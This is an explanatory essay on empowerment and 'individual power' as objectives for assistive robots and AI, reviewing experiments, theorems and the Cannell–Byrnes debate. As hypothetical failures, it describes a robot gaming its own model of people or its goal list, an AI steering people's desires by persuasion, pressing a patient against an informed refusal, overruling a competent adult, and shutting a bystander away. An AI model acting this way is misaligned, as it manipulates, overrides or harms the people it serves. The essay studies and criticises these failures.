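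| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal with every cell as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

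Goal inference worked better when the helper had a short, correct list of goals. Without one, the helper sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stopped next to the block, which gave the helper no further clue, and neither made progress. The empowerment helper avoided this problem but took longer, because it cleared space in directions the person did not need. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since switching to empowerment would free a person stuck beside a blocked goal.

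The test favoured empowerment somewhat, because every trial started with the person trapped, which the measure penalises. The results are less informative about a person who can already move freely and needs help with one particular task.

Du and colleagues then tested their approach with real people. As far as they knew, they were the first to use the idea behind empowerment to assist human users. Participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A software copilot could change the player's commands.

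Computing empowerment was too slow for training with people, so the copilot instead simulated possible futures and measured the variance of their final states. Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. If someone can reach only two points on a line, at −10 and +10, the variance is 100 and noise-free empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach all 21 whole numbers from −10 to +10, the variance drops to 37, while empowerment rises to 4.39 bits. Random gusts of wind would also increase the variance without giving the player any more control. Du and colleagues assume that noise is low and the same everywhere, which was reasonable for this game but would often be wrong for a robot in a home.

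With the substitute added to its reward, the copilot learned to steady the spacecraft, and players' landings succeeded significantly more often. This is good evidence that a rough measure of influence can help real people with a difficult control task. The copilot did not outperform one that knew where the player was trying to land.

The copilot also sometimes hindered players by swinging the spacecraft in a direction they did not want, and they did not report significantly more control with its help. Too much weight on empowerment makes this worse. A spacecraft has almost no future options once it lands, so the copilot may keep it in the air when the player wants to land. Researchers disagree about whether a lower weight solves the problem.

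*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* changed the measure to effective empowerment, the influence that people's actions have when they behave as they normally do. A helper trained to increase it gains little by opening a door the person never uses. The researchers tested such helpers in more complicated versions of the block world and in Overcooked, a video game about cooking together, and reported that they were useful in both. These tests were again in simulation. The method may also fail to help someone who has given up on a blocked door.

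The most recent trial with people tested a writing tool for programmers. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) describes a language model trained to complete only the code it could predict confidently and to stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. Eighteen people worked on a programming problem with this assistant and with an untrained version limited to short suggestions, in random order and without knowing which was which. The trained assistant was preferred by 78% of them (p = 0.015, meaning that such a lopsided result would be unlikely if people had no real preference). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's. The trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so part of its appeal may have been that it interrupted less. These results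 are evidence of usefulness. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion before it has any effect, but a robot arm has already moved by the time someone can object. The study did not measure injuries, near misses or any other indicator of physical safety around a machine trained this way.

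## Does more influence help a person reach their goals?

In Du and colleagues' block world, every goal was a cell on the grid, so a person with more influence could reach more goals. Outside such a grid, people can affect many things they don't want to change. Channel capacity counts every outcome a person can reliably bring about and perceive, whether or not anyone wants it.

### Two control panels

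Suppose a person who has to stay in bed can control the room only through a panel, and a robot can install one of two. Panel A has four buttons, which open the door, call a nurse, raise the bed and bring water. These are the only things the person ever wants. Panel B sets six coloured lamps to any combination of on and off, which gives 64 patterns that nobody cares about. For a single use of the panel, human empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits with panel A and log₂ 64 = 6 bits with panel B. A robot that maximises human empowerment therefore installs panel B, which does none of the four things the person wants.

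An engineer could correct this by leaving the lamps out of the robot's model of the person's senses. But the engineer would need to know in advance that nobody cares about the lamps, so the choice of sensors would implicitly specify what people want.

Suppose the robot installs panel A but crosses the wires, so that each button does what the next button's label says. Each press still has a distinct result, so human empowerment is still 2 bits, but a person who follows the labels never gets what they want.

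People can learn from such mistakes, and Salge and Polani relied on this when they argued that a robot with odd but consistent reactions would still be useful. Their argument is reasonable when there are four buttons and errors are harmless, but it doesn't help someone who first presses the nurse button in an emergency and has had no chance to learn what the robot will do.

### From reaching goals to having influence

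Ruiz-Serra and colleagues turned both problems into theorems in November 2026. They place a third quantity, which they call goal revelation, between empowerment and the ability to reach goals. Imagine an observer who does not know what a person wants but sees everything that happens. Goal revelation is the average number of bits the observer learns about the person's goal. In symbols it is I(G; ξ), where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the whole sequence of states. The chain of bounds is

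B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E

E is the closed-loop form of human empowerment, in which the person can react along the way. I(A → ξ) is the directed information from the person's actions to the states, which measures the influence the person exercises while pursuing goals. B is a minimum that rises with individual power, which scores how many goals the person could reach and how reliably.

The right-hand inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all possible ways of behaving, including pursuing one's goals. The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the states cannot carry more information about the goal than about those actions.

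For the left-hand inequality, suppose the observer guesses that the person wanted whatever came about. If people usually get what they want, this guess is usually right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the observer's error rate into bits:

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible goals, e is the highest error rate that the person's individual power allows, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. In the simplest version of the measure, a person who would reach each of four goals 90% of the time has an e of 10%, and B is 1.37 bits. If e is no lower than the error rate of random guessing, B is zero. This part of the proof assumes that all goals are equally likely and that no course of events fulfils two of them.

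These are the values for the two panels, assuming that a person who finds only lamps leaves them alone:

| Panel | Minimum B | Goal revelation | Influence exercised | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, working | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| A, wires crossed | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| B, lamps only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 bits |

None of the inequalities works in reverse. High empowerment does not imply that the person exercises any influence, since they may have no use for what they can control. If they play with the lamps at random out of boredom, they exercise up to 6 bits of influence, but the patterns carry no information about what they want. If they used the lamps to signal which of the four goals they have, goal revelation would rise to 2 bits, but they would still have no water.

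The general proof of the first failure uses a hub with several rooms leading off it and a board of switches. The person wants to enter a particular room. The robot can make either the doors or the switches respond to the person, but not both. In an example with four rooms, seven switches and three time steps, if the switches work, the person can flip one switch or wait at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never enter, which gives 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. A robot maximising empowerment therefore activates the switches and leaves every room shut. The gap grows without limit as the designer adds switches or time steps.

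The robot makes the same choice under Salge and Polani's original formula, which uses only the final reading instead of whole sequences of states. The switches can end in 64 patterns (6 bits), and the person can end in five places (2.32 bits), so the switches still score higher.

The proof of the crossed-wires failure also covers unreliable panels. With two goals and a panel that works 90% of the time, goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Swapping the two buttons leaves it at 0.9 bits, but the person's success rate drops from 90% to zero. So no formula based on goal revelation alone can guarantee that people reach their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with finding a one-step version of this in 2022: shuffling the keys of an assistive interface leaves the information from commands to results unchanged.

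Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out the derivations, wrote the code and drafted the text under one author's direction. The argument uses established theorems, and the examples are small enough to check by hand.

### How often the measures agree

A counterexample shows that something can go wrong but not how often, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each to get some idea of the frequency. In each state, a simulated person could choose from eight actions and wanted one of five outcomes. A random table gave the probability of each outcome after each action, and the person always chose the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted.

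Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and B 0.274 bits. The chain held in all 50,000 states, as it must if the proof and the code are correct. In a third of the states, at least two goals called for the same action, so no observer could have told those goals apart.

The more informative result is that empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state, out of 50, in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and B did so in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but that understates the agreement, because two unrelated measures would pick the same state only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also small. On average, the state with the highest B was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

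In these environments, empowerment is a fairly good guide to how well people can pursue their goals. But the simulation left out both kinds of failure, because every outcome was something the person might want and every person knew what each action did. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones) also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. A kitchen has far more outcomes and actions than that, and many of its possible states are of no interest to anyone.

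### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham propose to replace channel capacity with a measure that refers to goals directly. They represent a goal as a set of states, such as all the states in which the door is open. A person's goal-attainment capability is the probability that they would reach the goal if they pursued it, with a deduction for delay. The robot calculates it step by step:

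- C = 1 if the current state fulfils the goal
- C = 0 if the process has ended without fulfilling it
- otherwise, C = γ × the average C of the possible next states

The discount γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the door is certain to open after three steps, C is about 0.97. The robot repeats the calculation for every goal on a list, each time using a model of how the person would act if they had that goal. It does not have to guess which goal the person has.

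Individual power combines these capabilities into one number:

individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all goals g on the list, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. If a person can reach k goals with certainty and without delay, and no others, their individual power is log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms, of which these do most of the work:

| Axiom | What it requires | Effect on the formula |
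|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | It makes no difference which goal has which capability | Every goal has the same weight |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal the person cannot reach changes nothing | A capability of 0 adds 0 |
| Reliability preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | ζ is greater than 1 |
| Delay invariance | Discounting all capabilities equally does not change which state ranks higher | Each capability is raised to a fixed power |
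| Additivity | The powers a person has in two unrelated situations add up | The total is a logarithm |

The axioms for individual power determine its formula except for the value of ζ. The axioms for capability allow a wider family of formulas. Heitzig and Potham used the simplest one, which they call a pragmatic choice.

Their argument for setting ζ to 2 concerns people who have no control. Suppose there are four possible results, each of which is a goal. Someone who can choose freely has 2 bits of individual power. Someone who gets the same result whatever they do has 0 bits. If the result is random and the person cannot affect it, each goal has a capability of 25%, and individual power is (1 − ζ) × 2 bits. With ζ at 2 this comes to −2 bits, the mirror image of full control. Empowerment is zero in both cases without control, so it does not distinguish a fixed result from a random one. (Heitzig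 and Potham's general version requires every state, including the present one, to fulfil at least one goal, which keeps the score from going below zero.)

Some of the axioms are value judgements that people could reasonably reject. Neutrality gives escaping from a fire the same weight as changing the wallpaper. Reliability preference can favour narrowing a person's options. Suppose a bus takes someone to work half the time and to the clinic half the time, regardless of where they want to go. With ζ at 2, their individual power over these two goals is −1 bit. If the bus always went to work, their power would be 0 bits, and the robot would treat that as an improvement.

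Individual power solves the problem of the lamps if the list contains only the four things the person wants. Panel A then scores about 2 bits, and panel B adds nothing because it helps with none of them. The crossed wires are harder, because the robot has a reason to fix them only if it accurately models what the person believes. If its model correctly predicts that the person will go by the labels, every capability on the crossed panel is zero. In a model where the person somehow knows the wiring, every capability is as high as before.

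Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never lower than empowerment when a perfectly rational person makes a single choice, every outcome is its own goal, and ζ is 1. For example, if a lamp does the opposite of what it should 10% of the time, individual power is 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits. Individual power can be lower than empowerment if the person makes mistakes, because mistakes reduce individual power but don't change empowerment.

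### Allowing for mistakes

People do not always choose the best action for their goal, which economists call bounded rationality. Heitzig and Potham often represent it with a single number, β (beta). When a person has k options and wants one of them, the probability that they pick it is

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

With β at 0 the person picks at random, and with a very large β they never go wrong. If each option fulfils a different goal, individual power is log₂(k × p^ζ). More options raise k but lower p, so there is a best menu size of about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β and ζ both at 2, this is 6.4, so the robot would offer six options:

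| Options | Chance of picking the one wanted | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 71% | 1.02 bits | 2 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 12 | 40% | 0.95 bits | 3.58 bits |
| 64 | 10% | −0.50 bits | 6 bits |

A robot maximising empowerment would offer as many options as it could, because channel capacity is calculated from the action the person takes and so ignores any mistake made before it. The robot that maximises individual power offers only six. A person with six options still gets the wrong thing 40% of the time, and many people would probably prefer fewer options.

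The recommended size is also very sensitive to β. If β is 3 instead of 2, the best menu has about 19 options. The formula treats every wrong option as equally tempting, so it suits an unsorted list better than a menu arranged under headings.

The same reasoning can lead a robot to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B and says the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot acts only after hearing the same answer k times in a row, and starts again if the answers differ. Each answer takes one time step, with a discount of 0.99. The person's capability for either task is then

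C = γ^k p / (1 − γ^k q)

where p = 0.9^k is the chance that all k answers are right, and q is the chance that they are mixed and the robot has to start again.

| Answers required (k) | Capability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% |
| 2 | 96.4% |
| 3 | 95.8% |
| 4 | 94.1% |

The best choice is k = 2, so the robot takes the order, asks once whether the person is sure, and then obeys. Under the formula, the robot should obey at once if the error rate is 1% and ask twice if it is 30%. When the person is wrong nearly half the time, asking once is best again, because confirmations are then almost as unreliable as orders.

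The difference between asking once and asking twice is so small that a detail of the model can reverse it. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (August 2025), Heitzig and Potham used the same error rate and discount but did not discount the first round of answers, and their robot asked twice. Both versions assume that the robot considers only the person's present power. A robot that looked further ahead would ask more often, since the person keeps the power to decide until the robot acts.

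The model also treats mistaken answers as independent slips of the tongue, but many real mistakes recur when the person is asked again. Someone who wrongly believes a pan is empty will tell the robot to put it away, and will say yes when it asks if they are sure.

A person's power also depends on what they believe about the robot. In an example from the 2025 paper, a robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot tells the person which button triggers which task, and commits to that, a fully rational person can get either task, which gives them 1 bit of individual power. If the robot responds to the buttons but the person doesn't know how, they press one at random and get the task they want half the time. With ζ at 2, this gives them −1 bit, less than the 0 bits they would have if the robot did task A without asking.

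The robot therefore has a reason to label its buttons and keep to the labels. Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result, that a robot able to commit itself in advance loses nothing by doing so and usually gains. The proof assumes one perfectly rational person and a robot that always takes the top-scoring action. An empowerment-maximising robot has no such incentive to label its buttons or keep to the labels, because its calculation doesn't include what people believe.

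Heitzig and Potham's fuller model of human behaviour also includes habits and social norms, and allows β to vary with the situation. If a person thinks more clearly in a quiet room, the robot has a reason to turn off the radio before asking them to decide. Nobody has tested this behaviour, or the menus and confirmations, with real people.

### A robot that fetches a key

The 2025 paper reports one learning experiment, in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door kept the person from a green square they wanted to reach. The robot could move around, pick up a key and open the door, but it had no information about which square the person wanted to reach. Its list of possible goals contained every open cell.

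In the first stage of training, the software learned how the person would behave for each possible goal. In the second, it trained the robot by trial and error, with a reward based on the person's individual power. For this stage, Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2 and both discounts to 0.99. The robot chose its actions by soft maximisation, which means it took better-scoring actions more often but didn't always take the top one.

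In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then step aside so that the person could get through. Stepping aside is informative because a robot rewarded only for opening the door could have stayed in the doorway.

Heitzig and Potham call the experiment a proof of concept. It shows that a program can calculate this reward and learn several steps of helpful behaviour from it, but it provides no evidence that individual power works better than channel capacity. The only goals were cells to reach, as in Du and colleagues' block world, so opening the door raised both measures. The experiment had nothing like the menu or the order to confirm in panel B, and Heitzig and Potham did not train a second robot on empowerment for comparison. They describe how neural networks could extend the method to larger environments but report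 no results from them.

### The list of goals and the model of the person

A robot can compute channel capacity from a forward model and a choice of sensors. Computing individual power also requires a list of goals, a model of how people act on them and, when there are several people, a rule for adding up their power. A mistake in the list of goals or the model of how people act can make the robot unhelpful even when its score is high.

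The list of goals can be wrong even if it contains only things people want. Suppose a designer lists ten goals about tea, one for each combination of cup and strength, and one goal of calling a doctor. Since all goals have equal weight, losing the phone reduces individual power from log₂ 11 to log₂ 10, a loss of 0.14 bits. Losing the kettle reduces it to zero, a loss of 3.46 bits, so the robot will guard the kettle much more carefully than the phone.

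Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list is open to errors and manipulation, for example when some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest one alternative, which is to count every possible state as a goal so that nobody has to write a list. But then each of the 64 lamp patterns is also a goal, and a robot choosing a panel for someone who makes no mistakes would again prefer panel B.

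They also hope that designers can extract a general list of human goals from language models. This is more plausible now than it would have been in 2017, given how closely such models' judgments about harmful instructions match people's. A language model could presumably rank calling a doctor above the strength of the tea, but the formula can't use that ranking unless the designer gives up equal weights.

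Heitzig and Potham also describe a version that weights goals unequally. The robot would begin with no assumptions about what the person wants, update its beliefs as it watched them, and give more weight to more likely goals. This would bring back some risk of guessing wrong, which empowerment was supposed to avoid. How closely the robot resembled an ordinary assistant that infers goals would depend on how quickly it learned and forgot.

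The robot's model of the person can also be wrong in a different way, which Heitzig and Potham call "wishful thinking". With six options and β at 2, individual power is 1.09 bits. Raising β to 3 in the robot's model increases the calculated chance of a correct choice from 60% to 80% and individual power to 1.94 bits, although nothing has changed for the person. If training rewards high scores and the robot can influence its own model, it may learn to overestimate people. It would then offer them too many options and too few confirmations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could game its list of goals in a similar way, and say they are studying this and a possible remedy in a companion manuscript.

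Soft maximisation is partly a precaution against such errors. In the 2026 version, the probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βᵣ Q), where Q is the long-term human power the robot expects from the action, in bits, and βᵣ sets how strongly the robot favours high scores. With βᵣ at 1, the robot is twice as likely to choose an action if it expects one more bit from it. A robot that does not fully maximise its score is less likely to reach the extreme situations where a flawed measure does the most damage. But it will sometimes take actions it correctly rates as terrible. In an example from the 2025 paper, one of the available switches destroys the world, and such a robot has some chance of pressing it.

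Engineers could also use a system's logs to check whether people are getting what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second lower bound on goal revelation that needs only two statistics from those logs: how often people reach the goal they were pursuing, and how many of the listed goals are fulfilled on average, whether or not the person was pursuing them. If people reach their goal 90% of the time, and chance alone would fulfil it 25% of the time, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits.

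A success rate far below chance also makes the minimum positive. On the panel with crossed wires, where nobody ever gets what they want, the minimum is 0.42 bits, so an engineer has to check the success rate itself. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a robot on the minimum, because a system rewarded for its own measurement will corrupt it. The logs must also record which goal each person was pursuing, and in many homes the only way to find out would be to ask.

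## Do people want their future options maximised?

It is hard to write an accurate list of a person's goals. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argued that an AI with enough foresight does not need one. He had in mind systems at least as intelligent as people, and he used "empowerment" broadly to cover wealth, health, knowledge and social standing as well as the measure in bits.

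### Different aims, similar means

Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final aims need much the same things to achieve them. A composer and a mountaineer want different lives, but both need to stay alive and healthy and have some money. Writers on AI safety usually treat this as a warning, because an AI with almost any aim would have a reason to gain power for itself. Cannell is more hopeful, because if nearly all long-term aims require the same means, an AI can supply people with those means without knowing their aims.

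Uncertainty about what people will want strengthens the argument. Their values are complicated and change over time, so they are harder to predict the further ahead an AI plans. An error in the AI's model of those values would grow over the years, whereas health and money would remain useful whatever people came to want.

A capable AI will need a model of the world that includes itself and people. To maximise its own options, it would predict possible futures, find itself in each one and choose the future in which it had the most influence. To maximise a person's options, it would do the same calculation for that person. Cannell infers that nearly any technical obstacle to building an AI that maximises a person's options is also an obstacle to building one that maximises its own. That seems right for computational problems. But a person may dislike what an AI does to maximise their options,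 a problem that doesn't arise when the AI maximises its own because it has nobody else to satisfy.

Cannell compares the result to the golden rule. The AI treats a person as it would want to be treated in their place if it were selfish or looked far enough ahead. The argument therefore assumes a patient person with distant aims and an AI that can forecast far into the future. Someone who wants to finish a letter tonight needs a pen, even though money is more useful for most other aims.

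As evidence, Cannell cites simulated agents that maximise their own influence and so learn to use keys, escape predators and move to the centre of a maze. He says aims converge quickly compared with a human lifetime. But staying alive and mobile is most of what matters in those worlds, so we can learn little from the experiments about how soon real people's aims converge.

### Short and long horizons

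A helper with too short a horizon can get in the way. Cannell describes a 2021 experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in which a simulated helper acted to increase the number of states another agent could reach. The other agent's goal was a reward at the end of a tunnel, but the helper had no information about that goal. With a long enough horizon, the helper moved aside and let the agent through. With a shorter one, it blocked the entrance, because an agent inside a tunnel has few places to go.

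Salge and Polani call the horizon a critical limitation of their proposal. They describe the opposite choice in their comparison with environmental law, where a restriction now protects options later. They say that the mathematics allows for long-term effects, but that including them in practice would require methods for longer timescales and for planning at several levels of detail.

Changing the horizon can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a person in an electric wheelchair is in a long corridor, one cell wide. At each step they can stay still or move one cell either way, and their battery has charge for two more moves. A robot can plug the chair in, which holds it still for three steps and fills the battery to its capacity of 20 moves. The robot assumes it must charge the chair now or not at all, and models only the person's sense of position.

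| Horizon | Robot leaves the chair alone | Robot charges the chair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits |
| 5 steps | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |
| 10 steps | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits |

With a horizon of three steps, the robot leaves the chair alone, but with a horizon of ten, it plugs the chair in and holds the person still. The better horizon depends on the person's errand, which the formula does not include. The short one is better if they are on their way to answer the door, and the long one if they are setting out for the shops.

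Choosing a very long horizon does not solve the problem, because it hides short-term differences. A robot that looked a year ahead could lock someone in a room for an hour with almost no effect on its score. Only losses that last until the end of the year, such as a permanent injury, would still count.

Cannell nevertheless favours longer horizons. In the discussion of his essay, a reader named Stephen Zhao pointed out that the copilot Du and colleagues tested could keep a spacecraft hovering when the player wanted to land. Cannell replied that the game was too short. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot could live for years after landing, hovering would end in a crash, and maximising the pilot's options would mean landing safely. This is plausible, but it requires forecasting years of someone's life, and computing empowerment exactly is already impractical for a few dozen steps.

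Long forecasts also bring in options that nobody could use in practice. Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Nobody could work out what to type, yet a plain capacity calculation counts that wealth as almost as accessible as money in the bank. He suggests counting only outcomes that an agent could realistically work out how to reach. To do this for a person, the AI needs a model of how that person thinks as well as a model of the world.

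### Saving options and spending them

Part of the value of an option is that someone may use it. A person with $100 can buy a good dinner or many other things, but has fewer choices after buying the dinner. An AI that scores the person's options after each action will therefore count the dinner as a loss. Zhao gives the examples of a tourist who rides in a submarine and an environmentalist who agrees to be tied to a tree in protest. Both temporarily give up freedom of movement to do something they care about.

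Patience makes this worse. Suppose the $100 grows by 5% a year and more money buys a proportionally better dinner. If the person discounts enjoyment by 10% for each year of delay, waiting a year multiplies the value of the dinner by 1.05 × 0.90, or about 0.95, so they should eat now. If they discount it by only 3%, waiting multiplies the value by 1.05 × 0.97, or about 1.02, so they should wait, and because the same calculation applies every year, they never eat.

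The wheelchair robot can behave the same way. Suppose its horizon is 30 steps and the person has just used one of the 20 moves in a full battery. With 19 moves left, they can reach 39 cells, or 5.29 bits. If the robot stops them for three steps to refill the battery, they can reach 41 cells, or 5.36 bits. The robot therefore plugs the chair in again after every move, repeatedly interrupting the journey that the charge is for.

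The fault comes partly from assuming that each chance to charge is the last. If the robot charges the chair whenever the person asks, and includes this in its calculation, the person can reach 55 cells, or 5.78 bits, by setting off now and recharging on the way. Stopping to charge first would reduce this to 49 cells, or 5.61 bits. The robot then has a reason to let the person decide when to charge. This helps with a battery, which can be recharged, but not with money spent on a dinner, which can't be recovered on request.

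One of Cannell's replies was that much of what looks like spending converts one kind of option into another, since a dinner with friends strengthens friendships and a submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. This is partly true, but almost any pleasure can be redescribed as an investment, and people do not usually go on holiday to collect stories. Cannell accepted that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception.

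His main reply is that the AI should learn people's short-term wants separately and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why his title says "almost". This is sensible because people show what they want for dinner many times a year, so an AI can learn it, whereas nobody can observe what they will want in 30 years. However, a designer still has to decide where the short term ends and how much a dinner is worth in long-term options. Zhao warned that any fixed cut-off creates odd cases at its edge. For example, if the short term lasts a month, the AI would count a holiday five weeks away only as money lost.

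Cannell also suggests giving the AI the same discount rate as the person, so that it would trade some of their later wealth for present enjoyment as they would. He concedes that too much discounting undermines convergence, because impatient people with different aims no longer need the same means.

He also raised the possibility of having the AI maximise the options people have at a fixed time, such as 2048, and then leave them to use those options as they like. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated the essay with him, agreed that this would remove the reason to keep accumulating options forever. But the AI would still count every indulgence before 2048 as a loss, and after that its objective would give it no reason to help.

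### Enjoyment and suffering

Byrnes also objects that people want to have fun and to avoid suffering as ends in themselves. Cannell had written that curiosity, social status and even fun can be derived from empowerment. Byrnes says this could mean either that people learn during their lives that status and play are useful and pursue them for that reason, or that evolution gave people a direct liking for these things because they tended to make our ancestors more capable. Byrnes rejects the first reading because children play long before they could know that play is useful. Cannell mostly accepts the second.

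This concession supports Byrnes's argument, because the origin of a desire doesn't determine what a person wants now. If people evolved to like music because it once helped groups cooperate, they still want music when nobody needs to cooperate. An AI that maximised their options would have no reason to provide it.

The gap between empowerment and what people want is most serious with pain. A painkiller that makes a patient drowsy reduces what they can do over the next few hours. If the pain was not limiting their movements or choices, taking the drug lowers their empowerment, so a robot maximising human empowerment would withhold it. Measuring empowerment over a longer horizon might cancel the penalty, since the drowsiness wears off, but relief from pain would still not count as a benefit.

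An AI might also try to change what people want. Byrnes imagines two AIs. One spends Monday acquiring resources and gives them to someone on Tuesday. The other spends Monday making the person hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday they acquire more resources themselves. People would want the formula to favour the first, but Byrnes does not see how it would. Cannell answers that an AI more capable than people would do better to produce the wealth itself.

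That may often be true, but it is a claim about which method takes less effort, and persuasion can take very little. Cannell himself describes using clever words to steer people towards greater empowerment as "fairly low hanging fruit". He expects any such changes to be in people's long-term interest, but this assumes that their interest consists in having more options, which Byrnes disputes.

Whether the AI has an incentive to change people's desires depends on how it calculates their empowerment. Channel capacity at a given moment covers everything a person could do, regardless of what they want, so changing their desires does not raise it directly. But an AI that predicts how many options a person will have next year must predict how they will behave until then. A person who never spends anything will probably have more options, so the AI has a reason to make people more frugal.

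### Refusing treatment

People sometimes choose to give up future options. A person with an incurable illness may refuse a treatment that would prolong their life because they would rather spend their remaining time at home than in hospital. If the treatment would keep them alive and able to act at the end of the robot's horizon, refusing it lowers human empowerment. The robot would value their having the option to refuse, but it would have a reason to press them not to use it, or to delay passing on their decision if they did.

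Cannell argued more generally that when people no longer want to live, the wish comes from suffering. He thought most of them would choose relief instead if they could have it, so a well-designed AI would provide it. This is a good reason to offer care and support to anyone in distress, but it doesn't settle the case of a patient who has an incurable illness and has made an informed decision about their treatment. Cannell accepted that his convergence claim fails for people who do not want their options to continue.

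### Whose forecast counts

Another reader pointed out that people often restrict their options to stay safe, for example by putting up a fence to keep someone from falling down the stairs. Cannell replied that such a fence increases empowerment in the long run, because a serious injury or death would remove far more options than the fence does.

A plain capacity calculation does not support this reply, however long the horizon. Without the fence, a child can stay off the stairs and do everything they could do with it. Accidental stumbles aside, the fence can only reduce the number of places the child could reach. To justify the fence, the robot has to predict what the child will actually do.

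Suppose a child can reach 16 places in the house without a fence and 8 with one, so their empowerment is 4 bits without it and 3 bits with it. The robot predicts that without the fence, the child has a 30% chance of falling today and being confined to bed this evening, with an empowerment of 0 bits. The child's expected empowerment this evening is then 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 bits without the fence and 3 bits with it, so the robot puts the fence up. It would do so whenever it estimated the chance of a fall at above 25%.

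Cannell says that the AI should use its own forecast in such cases, because the child does not understand the danger. Most parents would agree. But the same calculation applies to an older person with an unsteady walk who knows the risk and still wants to sleep in their own bedroom upstairs. If the robot puts their chance of a fall at 26%, it closes off the stairs. Even a more accurate forecast would not show that the robot had any right to decide for them.

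This raises the problem of paternalism, which is interfering with someone's choices for their own good. A robot that considers only what people could do will leave the stairs open to a toddler, but one that acts on what it expects them to do may overrule a competent adult. One reader proposed that the AI should suggest ways to increase a person's options and act only with their permission. That would protect the adult, but a toddler cannot give meaningful permission, so somebody must still decide who is entitled to refuse.

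People can also consent in advance to limits on their options. Cannell notes that someone might increase their long-term options by committing now to a limit on their future access to an addictive drug. A robot that later enforces this limit is carrying out the person's own plan, which is easier to defend than imposing a limit it chose for them. But the person may change their mind for good reasons, and the robot would then have to choose between their earlier and later wishes.

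### Setting a limit on the score

Several of these problems arise because the AI keeps pursuing small gains after a person already has plenty of options. If the wheelchair robot, with its 30-step horizon, ignored any empowerment above 5 bits, it would let the person travel until the battery had only 15 moves left, instead of stopping them after every move. With a similar limit, someone with adequate savings could buy dinner without lowering the robot's score, and the robot would have no incentive to make them more frugal.

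Another way to limit Salge and Polani's measures is to use them as intended, to shape how a robot does its main job. If empowerment has a small weight and covers only the next few seconds, it can help a robot choose a route that leaves a doorway clear. This use doesn't depend on Cannell's claim about distant aims, and Byrnes's worry about AI changing people's desires hardly applies to it.

A limit does not help with pain, because a score that leaves out suffering still does so even when the score has a small weight. Designers still have to choose a horizon, and a robot that predicts people's behaviour still needs a rule for when its forecast may override their decision. A limit may not help when a person refuses treatment, since their options may fall below any level that the designer chose as enough. The robot then needs a separate rule that an informed refusal is final, whatever it does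 to the score.

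## What happens when there is more than one person?

Salge and Polani defined their three measures for one robot and one person, and gave no rule for combining several people's empowerment. Asimov's First Law covers every human, but human empowerment protects only the person whose actions and sensors the robot includes in its calculation. The calculation treats anyone else in the room as part of the surroundings.

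A robot that maximises only one person's empowerment may harm a bystander. Suppose a bystander blocks the person's doorway half the time, at unpredictable moments. Shutting the bystander in another room would raise the person's empowerment from 0.32 bits to 1 bit. The calculation doesn't include the bystander's loss, so the robot has a reason to shut them in.

Transfer empowerment has a similar bias. Two people who give orders to one robot share influence over it, so obeying a bystander makes the robot less responsive to the person it serves. The robot would score higher by ignoring the bystander, even when the bystander asks it to move out of the way.

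### Helping one person at another's expense

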